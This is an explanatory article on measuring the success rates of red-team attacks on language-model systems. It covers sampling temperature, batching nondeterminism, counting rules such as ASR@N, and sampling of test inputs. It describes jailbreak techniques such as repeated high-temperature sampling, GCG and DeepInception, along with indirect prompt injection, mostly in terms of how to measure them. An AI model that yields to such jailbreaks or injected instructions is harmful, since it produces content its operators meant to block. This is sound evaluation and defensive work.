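# Probabilistic red teaming of language-based AI systems

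## Why the methods for testing ordinary software fall short

Red teaming means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or misbehave. The name comes from American military simulations of the Cold War, in which red stood for the enemy team and blue for the home side, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The term passed into computer security, where it describes professionals who attack a building or a network to expose its weak points, and AI developers borrowed it from there. When a large language model drives the system, the attack is usually text. The tester types a request, reads the reply and decides whether the system has done something its makers meant to prevent. The same request can fail on one attempt and succeed on another, so probabilistic red teaming measures how often an attack works and how uncertain that figure is.

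In February 2024 Microsoft's AI red team released PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Toolkit), an open framework for automating attacks on generative AI systems. Microsoft reported that repeating an attack on traditional software would probably give similar results each time, whereas a generative system can answer the same input in different ways. Traditional software also has well-defined parameters and APIs (application programming interfaces, the documented ways one program calls another) that testers have tools to examine. The team concluded that generative systems need a testing strategy that allows for chance, which Counterfit, Microsoft's 2021 tool for attacking older kinds of machine-learning model, did not provide.

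### What a software tester relies on

Suppose an online shop has a function that is specified to take a parcel's weight in kilograms, from 0.1 to 30, and return the postage. The weight is a typed parameter, so the function should reject anything that isn't a number, such as the word "heavy". Programmers often get the edges of a range wrong, so the tester tries the boundary values 0, 0.1, 30 and 30.1. For each value, the tester writes an assertion, a line of code that compares the actual result with the specified one, such as £18 for a 30 kg parcel. If the function returns £0 for that parcel, the tester can give the programmer the exact call that failed. The programmer needs only one run of that call to reproduce the error and, after repairing the code, one more to confirm that the function returns £18.

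Ordinary software can also behave unpredictably. Flaky tests pass on some runs and fail on others although nobody has changed the code, often because the outcome depends on timing, a network or the order in which the tests run. Fuzzing uses chance deliberately, by feeding a program random or malformed inputs until something breaks. *What is AI red teaming?*, a Microsoft training page, therefore goes too far when it says that the same input to a traditional system would always produce the same output; the more careful 2024 wording is better. Even so, an input that has crashed a program during fuzzing will usually crash it again, and engineers treat flaky tests as defects to remove, whereas random choice is part of a language model's normal operation.

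A language model's API specifies the format of a call. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's reference page for its most capable model, lists text and images as permitted inputs, a maximum of 922,000 input tokens (words or fragments of words) and five levels of reasoning effort. A conventional tester could check all these limits with boundary values and assertions, but they don't determine which requests the model will refuse. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, when Claude Fable 5 declines a request, the caller receives the standard web code for success, with a field marking the refusal, because the call itself worked. A test that checked only for the success code would pass whether the model had declined a dangerous request or fulfilled it.

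Free text also lacks the clear boundaries that make boundary-value testing useful. CSET notes that some experts regard prompt attacks as closer to boundary or stress testing than to traditional network red teaming. But prompt attacks resemble boundary testing more in purpose than in what a tester can infer from the results. A tester who has checked a function on parcels of 0.1 and 30 kg has some reason to trust it at 15 kg, because weights are ordered. Phrasings of a request have no comparable order, so a system that refuses two of them may still answer a third.

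### How a model picks each token

At each step a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token. Temperature is a setting that makes this draw more or less random. If token *i* has score *z<sub>i</sub>* and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>i</sub>* / *T*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>* / *T*)

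where the sum runs over all tokens. Dividing by a small *T* stretches the gaps between scores. The distribution then sharpens, as teaching material from the University of New Mexico describes it, until unlikely tokens almost disappear; a large *T* flattens it and lets them compete. Suppose a model with a vocabulary of only three tokens is about to begin its reply to a harmful request. The scores below are invented.

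| First token | Score | Probability at temperature 1.0 | Probability at temperature 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 2 | 66.5% | 99.3% |
| Sure | 1 | 24.5% | 0.7% |
| Well | 0 | 9.0% | less than 0.01% |

The model appends the chosen token to the text and computes new scores from the longer text, so an early difference affects everything after it. If we assume for simplicity that replies give the harmful answer exactly when they open with "Sure", someone who sends the request once at temperature 1.0 has about a three in four chance of seeing nothing wrong. At temperature 0.2, a single try will almost certainly miss the problem, but a thousand tries would produce about seven harmful answers.

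The target system is the whole product under test, including the model, hidden instructions, filters, tools and surrounding software. The attack goal is the bad outcome the tester tries to cause, which in this example is an answer to one harmful request. An attempt is one input sent to the target system, together with the reply or run that follows. A judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether the attempt succeeded. The per-attempt success probability is the chance that a single attempt at the goal succeeds, which is 24.5% in the example at the higher temperature. Testers usually pursue many goals and report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of goals that the judge counts as achieved under a stated rule for counting attempts. Testers have to state the rule because allowing ten attempts per goal tends to produce a higher rate than allowing one, even against the same system.

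*PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024) describes six components, which cover most of these parts. Targets connect to the system under attack. Datasets hold prompts and templates. Converters transform an input before it is sent, for instance by translating it or turning text into audio. Scorers judge the replies using a fixed rule, a conventional classifier or another language model. Memory stores every exchange. Orchestrators combine the other components into an attack, which may be a single message or a conversation in which each new message depends on the score of the last reply.

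A scorer takes the place of the assertion in the postage test, although it can misjudge a reply in ways that a comparison of two prices cannot. Memory replaces the programmer's steps for reproducing a bug, but it only records what happened, and sending the same text again may not produce the same result. It stores both the original and the converted text, which matters because some converters are random and add their own variation to the target's. Automation lets a team test more prompts. In one exercise on a Copilot product, Microsoft's team generated several thousand prompts and scored the replies in hours instead of weeks. The team still probes by hand to find blind spots.

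### Where the variation comes from

Sampling is only one source of variation in a finished product. Microsoft's 2024 announcement lists four sources: the application's own logic, the model, the orchestrator with its plugins, and the wording of the input. A hypothetical airline assistant shows how they combine.

When a traveller asks an airline's AI system whether a ticket is refundable, the airline's software may add the date, the traveller's booking and part of the earlier conversation before the question reaches the model. Two identical questions can therefore reach the model as different inputs. The model then draws its tokens at random. An orchestrator (here the part of the product that selects which tools to call, not the PyRIT component of the same name) may look up the live fare rules on one run and skip them on the next, and the rules may have changed in between. The software may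 also edit or block the model's reply. Another traveller may ask the same thing in slightly different words and receive a different answer.

A test needs to treat wording as a separate source of variation. Resending an identical message can reveal variation from the application, the model and the orchestrator, but only rewording it reveals sensitivity to phrasing. A tester who sends one sentence a hundred times learns a good deal about how the system responds to that sentence but little about how it responds to paraphrases. Sending a hundred paraphrases once each covers more phrasings, but the results alone can't show whether a success came from a weakness to one phrasing or from chance.

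### Why temperature zero does not remove the variation

Setting the temperature to zero can reduce the variation between runs but may not remove it. In theory, the same input then gives the same output every time, because the software always takes the token with the highest score. However, Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes responses at temperature zero as mostly deterministic, with a small amount of variation still possible, and Anthropic warns in the reference pages for its Ruby library that results at 0.0 will not be fully deterministic.

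The remaining variation can be large. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes an experiment in which the researchers asked Qwen3-235B, an openly available model, to tell them about the physicist Richard Feynman. They repeated the request 1,000 times at temperature zero, let each reply run to 1,000 tokens, and got 80 different texts. The most common text appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

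The root cause is rounding. Computers store floating-point numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracts 10<sup>20</sup>, it returns 0, because the first sum is rounded to 10<sup>20</sup>, but if it subtracts 10<sup>20</sup> from itself before adding 0.1, it returns 0.1. A language model performs an enormous number of additions for each token. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference in rounding can change which one scores higher.

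The order of addition changes from one run to the next because of batching, according to Thinking Machines Lab. A server groups requests from many users and processes them together, and its low-level routines divide up their sums differently depending on the size of the group. That size depends on how busy the server is, which no individual user can see or control, so other people's requests help determine the reply. Another common explanation is that many processor cores work in parallel and the sum depends on which core finishes first. The lab rejects this for the ordinary running of language models, because the computations needed to produce text seldom depend on which core finishes first, and repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data a thousand times gives identical bits.

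To test this explanation, the lab replaced the routines with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 replies were then identical, which is strong evidence that batching caused the variation in that setup. However, the experiment used one model and one harmless question, so the figure of 80 can't be generalized to other prompts, and the experiment doesn't show how often rounding turns a refusal into a harmful answer.

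People who run their own model can adopt the fix. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding it to SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. The fix slows the model down. In a trial by Thinking Machines Lab with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the first version of the new routines and 42 after an improvement. Customers of a hosted service cannot install the new routines on the provider's machines.

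Perfect repeatability would solve only part of the tester's problem. It fixes the reply to one exact input, but a slightly different input may still get another reply. The tester may also be using a configuration that no user encounters, meaning the settings under which the target system runs, such as its temperature, hidden instructions and model version. With the invented scores above, the model at temperature zero always begins with "Sorry", so a tester would find no harm however many times they sent the request. Users of the same model at temperature 1.0 would get the harmful answer about a quarter of the time.

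### What a hosted system hides

On many current models, the caller can no longer choose the temperature. As of November 2026, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top_p, a related setting that limits sampling to the most likely tokens, from any request where the model reasons before answering. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, so these settings are never available on them. Developers can turn reasoning off on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The rule also covers log-probabilities, which would have let a tester read the chance of "Sure" directly instead of estimating it from repeated attempts.

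Anthropic has also restricted sampling settings. According to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 return an error if a request sets temperature, top_p or top_k (a cap on the number of candidate tokens) to anything but the default, and Claude Haiku 5.5 can do the same. For Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, Anthropic tells callers to omit all three. Other providers still offer some control. Cohere lets callers supply a seed, a number that fixes the random draws so that a repeated request returns the same text, but warns that model updates may invalidate it. The advice to test at temperature zero, common a few years ago, therefore no longer applies to several leading models, and their testers have to accept the variation and measure it.

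Sampling settings are a small part of what testers cannot see. Most red teams outside the developer's own staff have black-box access, which means they can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the model's weights or internal settings. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) observe that the most mathematical attacks typically require full access to the model, which most commercial systems do not give. They do not consider this a great handicap, because in their experience simple techniques often work as well or better, and real attackers tend to prefer them. In that respect, black-box access puts testers in roughly the position of a real attacker. However, it makes results harder to explain, because the model is usually one of several components and the tester sees only their combined output.

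One hidden component is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's input. A developer calling a model through an API writes it, but an outsider testing the finished chatbot normally cannot read it. Microsoft's training page advises teams to repeat their red teaming whenever the system prompt changes, because nobody can predict the effect without testing.

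Filters can also make a refusal hard to interpret. Claude Fable 5 runs safety classifiers, separate programs that look for forbidden content, on the incoming request and on the response as the model writes it. Anthropic tells the API caller which classifier declined a request, but a product built on the model need not pass that on to its users. A tester who sees only a polite refusal may not be able to tell whether the model declined or a filter stopped it. This matters to anyone who plans to use the same model with different filters, since Claude Mythos 5, released alongside Fable 5, does not include these classifiers.

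When a product routes requests between models, a tester may not know which model wrote a reply. For example, an optional setting in Anthropic's API reruns a refused request on a different Claude model. If a product uses this setting, a tester's hundred attempts may include replies from two models, and the resulting success rate measures both models combined.

Testers may also struggle to identify which version of a model they tested. OpenAI offers snapshots, which are names that let customers lock in one version so that its behaviour stays consistent. The only snapshot listed for GPT-6 Astra is "gpt-6-astra", which has no date. If OpenAI changed the model behind that name, testers who had recorded only the name could not tell from their notes which version had produced the results.

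## Deciding what the test is meant to measure

Suppose a tester sends each of 100 harmful requests to a chatbot ten times, and the judge marks 60 of the 1,000 replies as harmful. The tester could report a success rate of 6%, the share of replies that were harmful. If those 60 replies came from 30 different requests, the tester could also correctly report 30%, the share of requests that worked at least once. If two of the requests worked all ten times, the tester could correctly report 2%, the share that worked every time. A tester who picks a figure after seeing the results can make the same chatbot look fifteen times safer. Testers should therefore choose which rate to report before they send any prompt. The choice also determines what data they must collect, since a test that tries each request once cannot show how many requests would succeed within ten tries.

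Published results vary in the same way. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on analytical tasks, an agent running on the model GLM-5.3-Flash attempted each of 48 tasks three times. It succeeded at least once on 54.2% of them and all three times on 31.2%. These were ordinary tasks, but the same arithmetic applies to attacks. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a harm rate depends on the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling, as well as the model being tested.

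### The threat model and the estimand

A threat model is a statement of who attacks, what they want, what they can do and what counts as success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, turn this idea from computer security into a definition that a statistician can work with. They write mainly about jailbreaks, which are inputs or changes of settings that get a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse, though the scheme suits other attacks too. Their probabilistic threat model has three parts:

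- The success criteria, *s*, assign 1 to a reply that counts as undesirable behaviour for a given request and 0 to any other reply. They represent an ideal ruling, such as experts might reach by applying a company's policy, and not the output of any particular judge.
- The goal distribution, *D*, specifies which harmful requests are of interest and how much weight each one carries.
- The conditions, *C*, cover the attacker's resources, information and constraints, including whether the attacker developed the attack on the target system itself or on another model.

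A bank, for example, might test whether its customer assistant reveals other people's account details. The success criteria could be met by any reply that gives the correct balance or address of someone other than the logged-in user. The goal distribution could give the most weight to the requests that fraudsters make most often. The conditions could describe an outsider with black-box access who can send ten messages before the bank locks the account.

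Once the bank has settled these points, it can define its estimand, the true quantity that the measured rate should estimate. For a single attempt at each goal, the estimand is the probability that a request *P*, drawn from *D*, gets a reply *L*(*P*) that meets the success criteria:

*α* = Pr<sub>*P*∼*D*</sub>[*s*(*L*(*P*); *P*) = 1]

Nobody can observe *α* directly, so the tester has to use a finite list of requests in place of *D* and a fallible judge in place of *s*. The resulting ASR, the measured rate, can differ from *α* because of chance, because the list does not resemble *D*, or because the judge departs from *s*. A larger test drawn and scored in the same way reduces only the error due to chance.

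NIST, the American standards institute, draws a similar distinction in its publication AI 800-3 between a system's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark and its accuracy across the wider set of similar questions. It warns that the two can differ and need different calculations.

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. The estimands must be comparable, and each rate must be a valid measurement of its estimand. They illustrate the first condition with a drug trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Doctors would dismiss that comparison however many patients took part. Defining the quantity precisely is also not enough. Counting every reply that contains the word "hibiscus" as a failure is a clear rule, but it has nothing to do with safety.

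### Four ways to count attempts

When a tester tries the same goal several times, a counting rule has to turn those attempts into one result. Let *p* be the probability that a single attempt at a goal succeeds, and assume that *p* stays constant and that the attempts are independent.

A single attempt succeeds with probability *p*. The average over *N* attempts has the same expected value but varies less. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) accordingly treats the average over repeated runs as an estimate of first-attempt success.

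One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so all *N* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. In every other case at least one attempt succeeds, so the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. The probability that all *N* attempts succeed is the product of their individual probabilities, *p*<sup>*N*</sup>. The table applies the four rules to ten attempts.

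| Counting rule | Formula | *p* = 1% | *p* = 50% | *p* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | *p* | 1% | 50% | 90% |
| Average over ten attempts | *p* | 1% | 50% | 90% |
| At least one success in ten | 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>10</sup> | 9.6% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |
| Success in all ten | *p*<sup>10</sup> | under 0.01% | 0.1% | 34.9% |

An attack that works half the time can therefore score 99.9% or 0.1%, depending only on the rule.

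ASR@N is the share of attack goals achieved at least once in *N* attempts. People who test AI agents call the same measure pass@k, where *k* is the number of attempts. They also use pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts succeed, which *τ-bench* (Yao et al., 2024) introduced for work such as customer service, where an assistant has to be reliable. In those tests, success means the task was done properly, whereas in red teaming it means the target system misbehaved. If a developer counts each safe reply as a pass, the chance of passing all *N* attempts is (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>, which is 1 minus the red team's chance of at least one success.

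These formulas hold for one goal at a time, and putting an average *p* into them can give a badly wrong answer. If two requests out of ten always succeed and eight never do, the average success rate is 20%, and the share of requests that succeed at least once in 49 attempts is also 20%. If each of the ten requests instead succeeds 20% of the time, the average is still 20%, but nearly every request will succeed at least once in 49 attempts.

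Trials can also fail to be independent. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each shaped by the reply to the last, has not run a hundred independent trials. Kaur advises counting the whole campaign as one trial. To run another, the team has to start again with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over from the earlier campaign.

### The best of 392 samples against a single sample

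The main case Chouldechova and colleagues examine is a 2023 comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own method, Generation Exploitation, and 0.31 for an established one, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), and concluded that theirs was more effective.

For Generation Exploitation, Huang's team drew eight replies to each request under each of 49 sampling configurations, or 392 in all. A scoring model picked the most promising reply, and the judge evaluated only that one. For GCG, which searches for text to append to the request, the judge evaluated a single reply produced under one fixed configuration. Generation Exploitation's 0.89 was therefore close to an ASR@392, while GCG's 0.31 was a one-attempt rate.

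If a request has a 1% chance of succeeding per sample, the chance of at least one success in 392 samples is 1 − 0.99<sup>392</sup>, or 98%. By the same formula, if every request were equally hard, a chance of less than 0.6% per sample would be enough to produce the reported 0.89. The two figures therefore don't establish which attack is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have given GCG credit for any success among 392 of the 500 versions it generated for each request.

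They then tested how much the sampling configuration mattered by drawing 49 replies to each of 100 requests under every configuration. On the 13B model, the one-attempt rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on a given attempt, while others went from almost no chance to a small one. Over 49 attempts, a 5% chance per attempt gives a 92% chance of at least one success. On the smaller 7B chat model, the one-attempt rate also rose more clearly with temperature, so temperature can matter even without repeated attempts.

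In a separate experiment, the team tested whether elaborate jailbreaks work better than repeating the original request. They took 160 requests from a study by Chu and colleagues, which compared 17 jailbreak methods, and sent each one unaltered to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at temperature 2.0. At least one reply succeeded for 83% of the requests. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates of 88% for the best jailbreak on that model and less than 60% for most of the others. They had allowed each jailbreak about 50 attempts but had sent the unaltered requests only once, with a 31% success rate. Much of the jailbreaks' apparent advantage may therefore have come from the extra attempts.

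The 0.83 and the 0.88 are not strictly comparable, because the two teams used different judges. The rerun also used an unusually high temperature. The 0.83 is weak evidence of danger, because Chouldechova and colleagues found that many of the 160 requests, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, were not clearly harmful.

A later experiment used a lower temperature. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat at temperature 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running open models. With one reply per request, none succeeded. With 100 replies per request, 50%, 80% or 100% of the requests succeeded at least once, depending on which of three judges scored them (a later section explains why judges disagree). One author's informal reading put the figure at about 42%. The exact percentages are uncertain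 because the team did not repeat the whole experiment, but even the lowest is far above zero.

The same researchers showed that changing the attempt limits can reverse a ranking. On Vicuna 7B, another open model, an attack that rewrites the request scored 64% and an attack called DeepInception, which sets the request inside a story, scored 32%. But the rewriting attack could generate up to 25 replies per request, and DeepInception only one. When both could generate up to five, DeepInception scored 66% and the rewriting attack 16%. The number of replies may not explain the whole reversal, because the new limits also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one.

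Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, so these rates don't show how often current models fail, but the counting problem applies to any system whose replies vary. Anyone who claims that an attack works better than the plain request should test both with the same number of attempts, the same configuration and the same judge.

### Which count suits which user

Counting a goal as achieved after a single success makes sense for an attacker who needs only one harmful answer. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) object in *The Great Pretender* that this practice treats a prompt that works once in ten tries like one that works every time. Their measure, Consistency for Attack Success (CAS), counts a prompt only if all *k* verdicts on it are "harmful". If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of this is *p*<sup>*k*</sup>, which approaches zero as *k* grows for any prompt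 that sometimes fails.

The measure has two versions. CAS-gen tests whether the attack is reliable by sending the prompt *k* times with different random seeds, and CAS-eval tests whether the verdict is reliable by running the judge *k* times on a fixed jailbreak. The best-known result, that success rates fall by 12 to 24 percentage points as *k* goes from 1 to 10, comes from CAS-eval. The fall vanished when the researchers set the judge's temperature to zero, so it is evidence of noisy judges and doesn't show how often attacks fail on a second try. The precision of the figures is also hard to assess, since the paper mentions a 10-prompt evaluation set in one place and 1,000 prompts in another.

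Monteuuis and colleagues call published success rates inflated. The criticism is fair if readers take a rate as the chance that a prompt will work the next time someone sends it. It has less force for an attacker who can easily retry, and *The Great Pretender* accepts in its appendix that at-least-once counting suits an attacker who needs only one success.

An operator who wants to predict the harm from ordinary use needs the one-attempt rate, preferably averaged over repeats, with each goal weighted by how often users raise it. If 10,000 users each make one risky request a month and the average rate is 0.2%, the operator should expect about 20 harmful replies a month. An operator worried about a determined attacker needs ASR@N, with *N* set to the number of attempts that attacker could make before losing access. When *N* is too large to test directly, the operator has to extrapolate, which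 a later section covers.

The share of goals that succeed on every attempt is useful to people who need an attack to work each time, such as an engineer checking a repair. If a prompt always worked before the repair, a single refusal afterwards is good evidence that something has changed. If it worked one time in ten, the engineer would see a refusal nine times out of ten even if the repair had done nothing.

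Defenders also have to consider attackers who switch between versions of an attack. As Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) argue in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, a headline rate usually describes the version that did best, whereas a defender needs to know how many goals are vulnerable to at least one version. Suppose three versions each succeed on a different 30% of goals. The headline rate would be 30%, but an attacker who tries all three can achieve 90% of the goals.

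A team writing for several kinds of reader can publish more than one measure, as long as it labels each one. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a test of autonomous agents, defines the average score, the share of tasks passed at least once, and the share passed every time.

### When one failure is enough

Some red teamers would reply that they don't need a rate, because their job is to show that a failure exists. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this. They describe such red teaming as a kind of "existence proof" that produces examples of bad behaviour and reveals unexpected problems, and they do not ask these red teamers for measurements. For example, if a developer claims that a system never reveals customers' addresses, one genuine example refutes the claim.

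Kaur quantifies the strength of such an example. Let *ε* be the probability that the testing procedure reports a failure that the system cannot produce. A reproduced failure then multiplies the odds that the system can produce it by 1/*ε*, or 100 if *ε* is 1%. When the failure is rare, a test that finds nothing barely changes those odds.

A single example is enough to show that a failure can happen. It can't show that the failure is common, that a new version is safer or that one attack is stronger than another, because those are claims about rates. Even a single example needs good records, because the failure may be hard to reproduce. If a prompt triggers the failure 1% of the time, an engineer who tries it ten times has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong and may dismiss the report.

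### What to log for each attempt

Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an older model, shows the problem with reporting only a total. According to Kaur, the card counts 4 of 328 prompts as having produced a harmful response, but the testers drew five replies to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful replies. If a prompt counted when at least one of its five replies was harmful, the rate per reply could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.2%. Chouldechova and colleagues had the same problem, and ran their own experiments because the existing logs were not detailed enough to recalculate the published rates.

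Nguyen and colleagues and Kaur both publish lists of what a team should record. For recomputing rates, the essential entries for each attempt are:

- the attack goal, with an identifier that stays the same across attempts
- the exact input, after any translation or rewriting, and any earlier messages in the conversation
- the attempt's place in the sequence, the search or campaign it belongs to, and whether it made use of earlier replies
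- the configuration, including the model version, the system prompt where the tester can see it, the sampling settings and any random seed
- the full reply, or the error, block or retry that occurred instead
- every verdict and raw score, with the judge's version, instructions and threshold for success
- the planned number of attempts and the reason for stopping.

The log should also include the counting rule. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, lets a tester specify this rule as a setting. According to the institute's *Scoring Metrics*, a tester who runs each task five times can request both the mean and "pass_at_5" and choose one as the headline figure, which Inspect then writes to the log.

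From such a log, anyone can recompute the rates. If a goal succeeded in *c* of *n* independent attempts, the average is *c*/*n*. To estimate the result for a smaller number of attempts, *k*, the tester considers every group of *k* attempts that the log contains. Writing C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*, *τ-bench* gives these estimates:

at least one success in *k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

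success in all *k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Suppose three of ten attempts at a goal succeeded, and the tester wants to estimate the chance that at least one of two attempts succeeds and the chance that both do. The ten attempts form 45 pairs. Of these, 21 contain no success and three contain two, so the estimates are 24/45, or 53.3%, and 3/45, or 6.7%. Averaging the first estimate over all goals gives ASR@2. If none of the attempts succeeded, the formula gives zero for every *k*, but the true probability may still be above zero, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns.

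Both formulas assume that the tester completed all *n* attempts. Many automated attacks stop at the first success to save money. Their logs still record whether the attack achieved each goal within the limit, but not how often it would have worked if it had continued.

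## Choosing the inputs to send

After defining the estimand, testers must choose a finite list of inputs to represent the goal distribution. Nobody can list every sentence that people might type into a chatbot, so testers pick factors that may affect the result, such as the category of harm, the attack strategy, the language, the phrasing and the length of the conversation, and give each factor a few levels. Each combination of levels is one cell of a grid.

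The factors should suit the product. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from the harm that a failure could cause and working backwards to the ways it could happen. They also advise against testing attacks that require more capability than the model has, such as encoded instructions that a small model can't decode. Their team imitates ordinary users as well as attackers, because some people run into failures by accident.

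In *ASTRAL*, Ugarte, Valle and colleagues (2025) built a grid from 14 categories of harm, six writing styles (slang and role play, for example) and five persuasion techniques. A language model wrote three prompts for each of the 420 combinations, or 1,260 in all. For comparison, the team drew 1,260 prompts from an existing dataset, 90 per harm category. On five of the seven models tested, at least two of the three versions of their generator found more than twice as many failures as the dataset did. The grid may not explain all of this difference, because the generator also worked from examples that had already drawn unsafe replies from GPT-3.5, one of the seven models. The models are now old, but the layout of the grid is still a useful pattern.

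### Weighting each group by its share of use

A grid with equal numbers of inputs in every cell does not reflect how people use a product. Stratified sampling deals with this by dividing the inputs into groups, called strata, testing each group separately and weighting the results. The numbers below are invented.

| Stratum | Share of use | Failure rate | Failures per 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
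| Everyday questions | 90% | 0.5% | 45 |
| Sensitive topics | 9% | 2% | 18 |
| Deliberate attacks | 1% | 20% | 20 |

The overall failure rate is the sum of each stratum's rate multiplied by its share of use:

0.90 × 0.5% + 0.09 × 2% + 0.01 × 20% = 0.83%

A simple average of the three rates gives 7.5%, about nine times too high, because it treats deliberate attacks as a third of all use.

It still makes sense to send the same number of inputs from each stratum. A random sample of 1,000 real messages would contain about ten attacks, of which about two would succeed. That is too few to learn much about a stratum that causes almost a quarter of all failures. If the tester instead sends about 333 inputs from each stratum, roughly 67 of the attacks should succeed. The weights then correct for the oversampling.

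The weights can come from usage logs, but a new product has none, so its testers should try several plausible sets of weights. If attacks made up 3% of use and everyday questions 88%, the overall rate would rise to 1.22%. The 20% is the relevant figure for an operator worried about a determined attacker, since attackers choose which stratum to use.

Sampling in proportion to a benchmark's categories reproduces the mixture its creators chose, which may differ from what a particular product's users ask. For example, *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* used 100 prompts from HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful requests, and kept the benchmark's seven harm categories in their original proportions.

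### Covering combinations of factors

Some failures appear only when two factors coincide, for example when a conversation is both long and in Welsh. Testing every combination soon becomes expensive, so software engineers often use a covering array, a smaller set of tests in which every pair of levels appears at least once. Three factors with two levels each have eight combinations, but four tests cover all the pairs:

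| Test | Language | Conversation | Phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English | one message | direct |
| 2 | English | ten messages | role play |
| 3 | Welsh | one message | role play |
| 4 | Welsh | ten messages | direct |

The reduction in tests grows with the number of factors. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (2026) gives an example in which ten two-level factors have 1,024 combinations, but six tests cover every pair. In the grid that Ugarte and colleagues used, 84 of the 420 combinations would be enough to cover every pair.

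This kind of covering array can miss failures that occur only when three factors combine. The four tests above, for example, never try a ten-message role play in Welsh. Testers also need to run each row several times, because a pair that makes a language model fail only 20% of the time will usually not cause a failure in a single attempt.

The guarantee also covers only the factors on the tester's list. *M³-Test* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, recommends judging a set of tests by both the failures it exposes and the inputs it covers, because earlier work on neural networks found that the two can diverge.

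A very large test can still have poor coverage. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) examined benchmarks for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email, web page or other material that an AI agent will read. It classified each attack by nine properties with two possible values each, such as whether the user can see the instruction and whether it takes effect only under some condition. Taking the properties two at a time gives 144 possible pairs of values, and nine benchmarks combined left 19 untested. One benchmark has 208,095 attack samples, but they all come from four scenarios.

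The team then had a model rewrite 40 existing test cases so that each had three chosen properties. The rewritten cases exposed successful attacks that the originals missed. The team accepted a rewritten case if it had those properties, whether or not the attack worked, so this result is good evidence for filling gaps deliberately.

### Why one wording is a sample of one

Even within a single cell, people can phrase the same request in many ways, and repeating one wording shows only how the system responds to that wording. Paraphrase sampling means writing several versions with the same meaning and testing them all.

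Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, tested five models on 370 harmful requests. They sent each request in a standard English wording and four other forms: a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question. Depending on the model, between 5% and 13% of the requests got a safe reply in the standard wording and an unsafe one in at least one other form. For two of the models, the team also sent the standard wording five times at temperature zero. The text of the replies often changed, but no verdict changed from safe to unsafe, so repetition revealed none of these failures in those two models.

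No wording was the most dangerous for every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe replies to 14.9% of the requests in the standard wording and to a smaller share in each of the other four. The average across all five was about 10%, but 27.8% of the requests produced an unsafe reply in at least one wording, because different requests failed in different wordings. Testing only the standard wording would therefore have overstated the average rate and understated how many requests were vulnerable, which is another reason to choose the counting rule first. The rewordings were also less varied than they look, since three of the four relied on the same Chinese translation software.

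A formula shows how to divide a fixed number of attempts between new wordings and repeats. Suppose a tester draws *m* wordings at random from a large pool and sends each one *r* times. If *B* is the variance of the success probability between wordings, and *W* is the average variance between repeats of the same wording, the variance of the measured average is

*B* / *m* + *W* / (*mr*)

Extra repeats shrink only the second term. In a hypothetical example, one wording in ten succeeds half the time and the others never do, so the true average success rate is 5%. The table shows three ways to use 100 attempts. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured average and the true one.

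| Wordings | Repeats of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 15 percentage points |
| 20 | 5 | 3.7 percentage points |
| 100 | 1 | 2.2 percentage points |

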